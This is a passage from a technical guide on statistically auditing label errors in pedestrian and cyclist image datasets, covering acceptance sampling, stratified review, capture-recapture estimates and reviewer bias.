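Requiring a perfectly clean sample can fail good datasets. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted limit, a sample of 3,000 will be clean only 22% of the time. A larger sample in which a few errors are acceptable is more forgiving:

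| Errors allowed | 95% upper bound | Sample needed for a bound of 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10,500 | 57% |

Factories use the same idea, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. Klie and colleagues proposed it for annotated datasets in 2024. They found that it could need up to 50% fewer examples than estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees, because it only involves deciding whether the labels are good enough to accept.

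Before the review starts, the developer has to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to correct the one error in a failed sample and draw another sample. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of having no errors, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten such samples has none.

In the running example, 1.3% of the unflagged labels are wrong, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about 39 errors. No sampling plan will lower that error rate, so the developer needs a better check, a larger review budget or a good reason to accept a higher rate.

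Small samples can also leave it unclear whether relabelling has improved the labels. Penquitt and colleagues estimated how often the class was wrong in the original annotations and in their own. The estimates were 1.4% and 3.0% for Pascal VOC, and 3.9% and 4.4% for COCO. The new labels look slightly worse in all four datasets, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the new labels may have faced a stricter comparison with expert judgement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 1.4% and 3.0%, they would have needed about 1,300 objects from each set of labels. The intervals they report are typical of samples of a few hundred at most.

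### Sampling by class and hazard

A low overall error rate can hide a group in which every label is wrong. Suppose the 95,000 unflagged crops include 40 people pushing bicycles at night, all labelled "cyclist". They make up 0.04% of the crops, which is within a limit of 0.1%, and a random sample of 3,000 has a 28% chance of containing none of them.

The developer can deal with this by sampling each class and each hazardous situation separately and checking small groups in full. The next table shows what such a review might find in the unflagged crops.

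| Group | Crops | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users, any label | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Others labelled "cyclist" | 9,800 | 800 | 10 | 123 |
| Others labelled "pedestrian" | 25,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 350 |
| Others labelled "no person" | 60,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 720 |

The estimates add up to about 1,240 errors, or 1.3%, the same as before. The review also shows that a quarter of the wheelchair users have the wrong label. A simple random sample of 3,000 probably would not have established this, because it would include only about six wheelchair users.

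The overall estimate must weight each group's error rate by the group's size in the full dataset. Adding up the raw results would give 86 errors in 3,000 crops, or 2.9%, which is more than twice the true rate because the review deliberately oversampled wheelchair users.

The groups must not depend entirely on the recorded labels, because a wheelchair user labelled "no person" will be missing from a sample of crops labelled "pedestrian". To find such cases, the developer could search the images by content or use notes about where and when each was taken. Any wheelchair users the search misses end up in one of the other groups, where they are unlikely to be sampled.

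Bounding the error rate separately for many groups requires a larger sample from each. If a developer checks 300 examples from one group and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on that group's error rate is 1%. With 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one wrongly passes could be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, the developer needs about 600 error-free examples per group.

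### Sampling whole images for missing objects

People who were never labelled do not appear in any list of crops, so the developer has to sample whole images. The expert search that Penquitt and colleagues ran on 600 random KITTI images also covered 600 each from Pascal VOC and COCO, and all 500 validation images from Cityscapes. The experts counted the objects missing from the original and the new annotations:

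| Dataset | Missing from the original annotations | Missing from the new annotations |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% ± 1.3 | 11.6% ± 0.8 |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% ± 1.7 | 9.3% ± 1.3 |
| COCO | 13.1% ± 1.0 | 6.1% ± 0.7 |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% ± 0.6 | 3.8% ± 0.3 |

The margins are probably too narrow. The formula behind them treats every object as a separate random draw, but the experts drew images, and objects in the same image tend to be missed together. One dark, crowded street can account for a dozen omissions. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

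design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the average number of objects per image, and ρ measures how similar objects in the same image are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten objects per image and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so ±1.0 becomes about ±1.4.

A second problem can't be corrected with a formula. Three experts searched for missing objects, but only one looked at each image, so the results don't show how many objects the experts overlooked. The true shares of missing objects may be higher.

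### Estimating errors from two reviews

If two people search the same material independently, the overlap between their findings suggests how much both have missed. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of errors that each reviewer finds, and m the number that both find. The estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors and the other 50, with 30 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, then 50 is half the total, and the total is about 100. Together the reviewers found 80 different errors (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

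With these numbers, the margin of error is about ±15. The estimate is much less reliable when there are few errors. If one reviewer finds six errors and the other finds five, the estimated total is 10 if they found three of the same errors, 15 if they found two and 30 if they found one.

The calculation assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any of the 50 easy ones and a 30% chance of finding any of the 50 hard ones:

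errors found by each reviewer = 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3 = 60

errors found by both = 50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.3² = 45

estimated total = 60 × 60 / 45 = 80

Together they find 75 errors, so the developer would conclude that five are left when there are really 25. The estimate is too low because the reviewers find the same errors hard to spot, even though they have not talked or copied from each other.

Errors that neither reviewer can see do not affect the estimate. If both reviewers follow guidelines that wrongly class people pushing bicycles as cyclists, another 40 errors of that kind would raise the true total to 140 but leave the estimate at 80. The same happens when two checks are used in place of the reviewers and their trial models have learned the same systematic error.

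False reports make the estimate too high. If each reviewer also reports five correct labels as errors, and each picks a different five, the estimate rises from 80 to 94 even though no one has found another real error. Someone therefore has to confirm the reported errors before the developer uses the formula. The estimate is also too high if the reviewers have different specialities, such as day and night scenes, because their findings will overlap less.

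For label errors, the larger problem is probably that the same errors are hard for both reviewers to find, so the estimate is safest treated as a minimum. Giving the reviewers different evidence helps most. For example, one could work from the still image and the other from the video or lidar recording.

### When the reviewers are wrong

The bound of 3/n also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only a share s, it becomes

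p ≤ 3 / (s × n)

If s is 75%, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a bound of 0.13% rather than 0.1%, and the developer needs 4,000 clean labels to support a bound of 0.1%. The developer can estimate s roughly by comparing two reviews of the same material. In the first example above, the first reviewer found 30 of the 50 errors that the second reviewer found, which gives an estimate of 60%. This estimate is likely to be too high if both reviewers find the same errors hard to spot.

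False reports matter even more when real errors are rare. Suppose reviewers notice 75% of wrong labels but also reject 1% of correct ones. If 1.3% of the labels are wrong, the share they report will be

0.75 × 1.3% + 0.01 × 98.7% ≈ 2.0%

About half of the reported errors are then correct labels. In a dataset with no errors, the reviewers would still report 30 errors in a sample of 3,000. The developer can estimate both rates by adding examples to the sample for which experts have already settled the correct label, giving some the right label and some a wrong one. The result applies only to mistakes like the planted ones.

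Reviewers' answers also depend on what they see on the screen. In Penquitt and colleagues' project, annotators normally saw a proposed class for each object. For a small set of objects, the researchers also collected labels without showing a proposal, then compared how often people chose the proposed class with and without seeing it. They also tried to correct for the difference statistically.

| Images | Extra support for the proposed class | After correction |
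|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | +16.8 points | +7.2 points |
| Pascal VOC | +7.0 points | +3.2 points |
| Cityscapes | +6.1 points | +5.5 points |
| COCO, animals | +4.5 points | +3.5 points |
| KITTI | −1.8 points | −1.5 points |

For kitchen objects, a class that six of 11 people would choose without a suggestion would get about eight votes if it were suggested. KITTI showed no such bias, perhaps because its classes, such as cars and pedestrians, are easier to tell apart than bowls and cups. The correction more than halved the bias for kitchen objects but removed only about a tenth of it in Cityscapes. A developer who relies on a correction therefore has to measure the bias on their own dataset, which still requires some labels collected without suggestions.

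Reviewers searching for label errors can be biased towards the label they are shown. If they see the recorded label, they may accept it when it is wrong, which makes the remaining error rate look too low. If they see a class suggested by a model, they may wrongly accept that instead, which makes the check look more precise than it is and can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

Blind review avoids both problems. The reviewer chooses a class without seeing the recorded label, the model's suggestion or the detection score. Flagged and unflagged crops should appear in the same queue, because a reviewer who knows a crop was flagged will look harder for a reason to reject its label. Penquitt and colleagues used their blind labels only as a reference for measuring the bias, so they did not test whether blind review finds more label errors.

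Blind review takes longer. If reviewers accidentally mislabel 2% of crops, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 60 disagreements with correct labels, on top of the real errors. A second reviewer has to settle the disagreements, and should see the two labels in random order without being told which one is already in the dataset.
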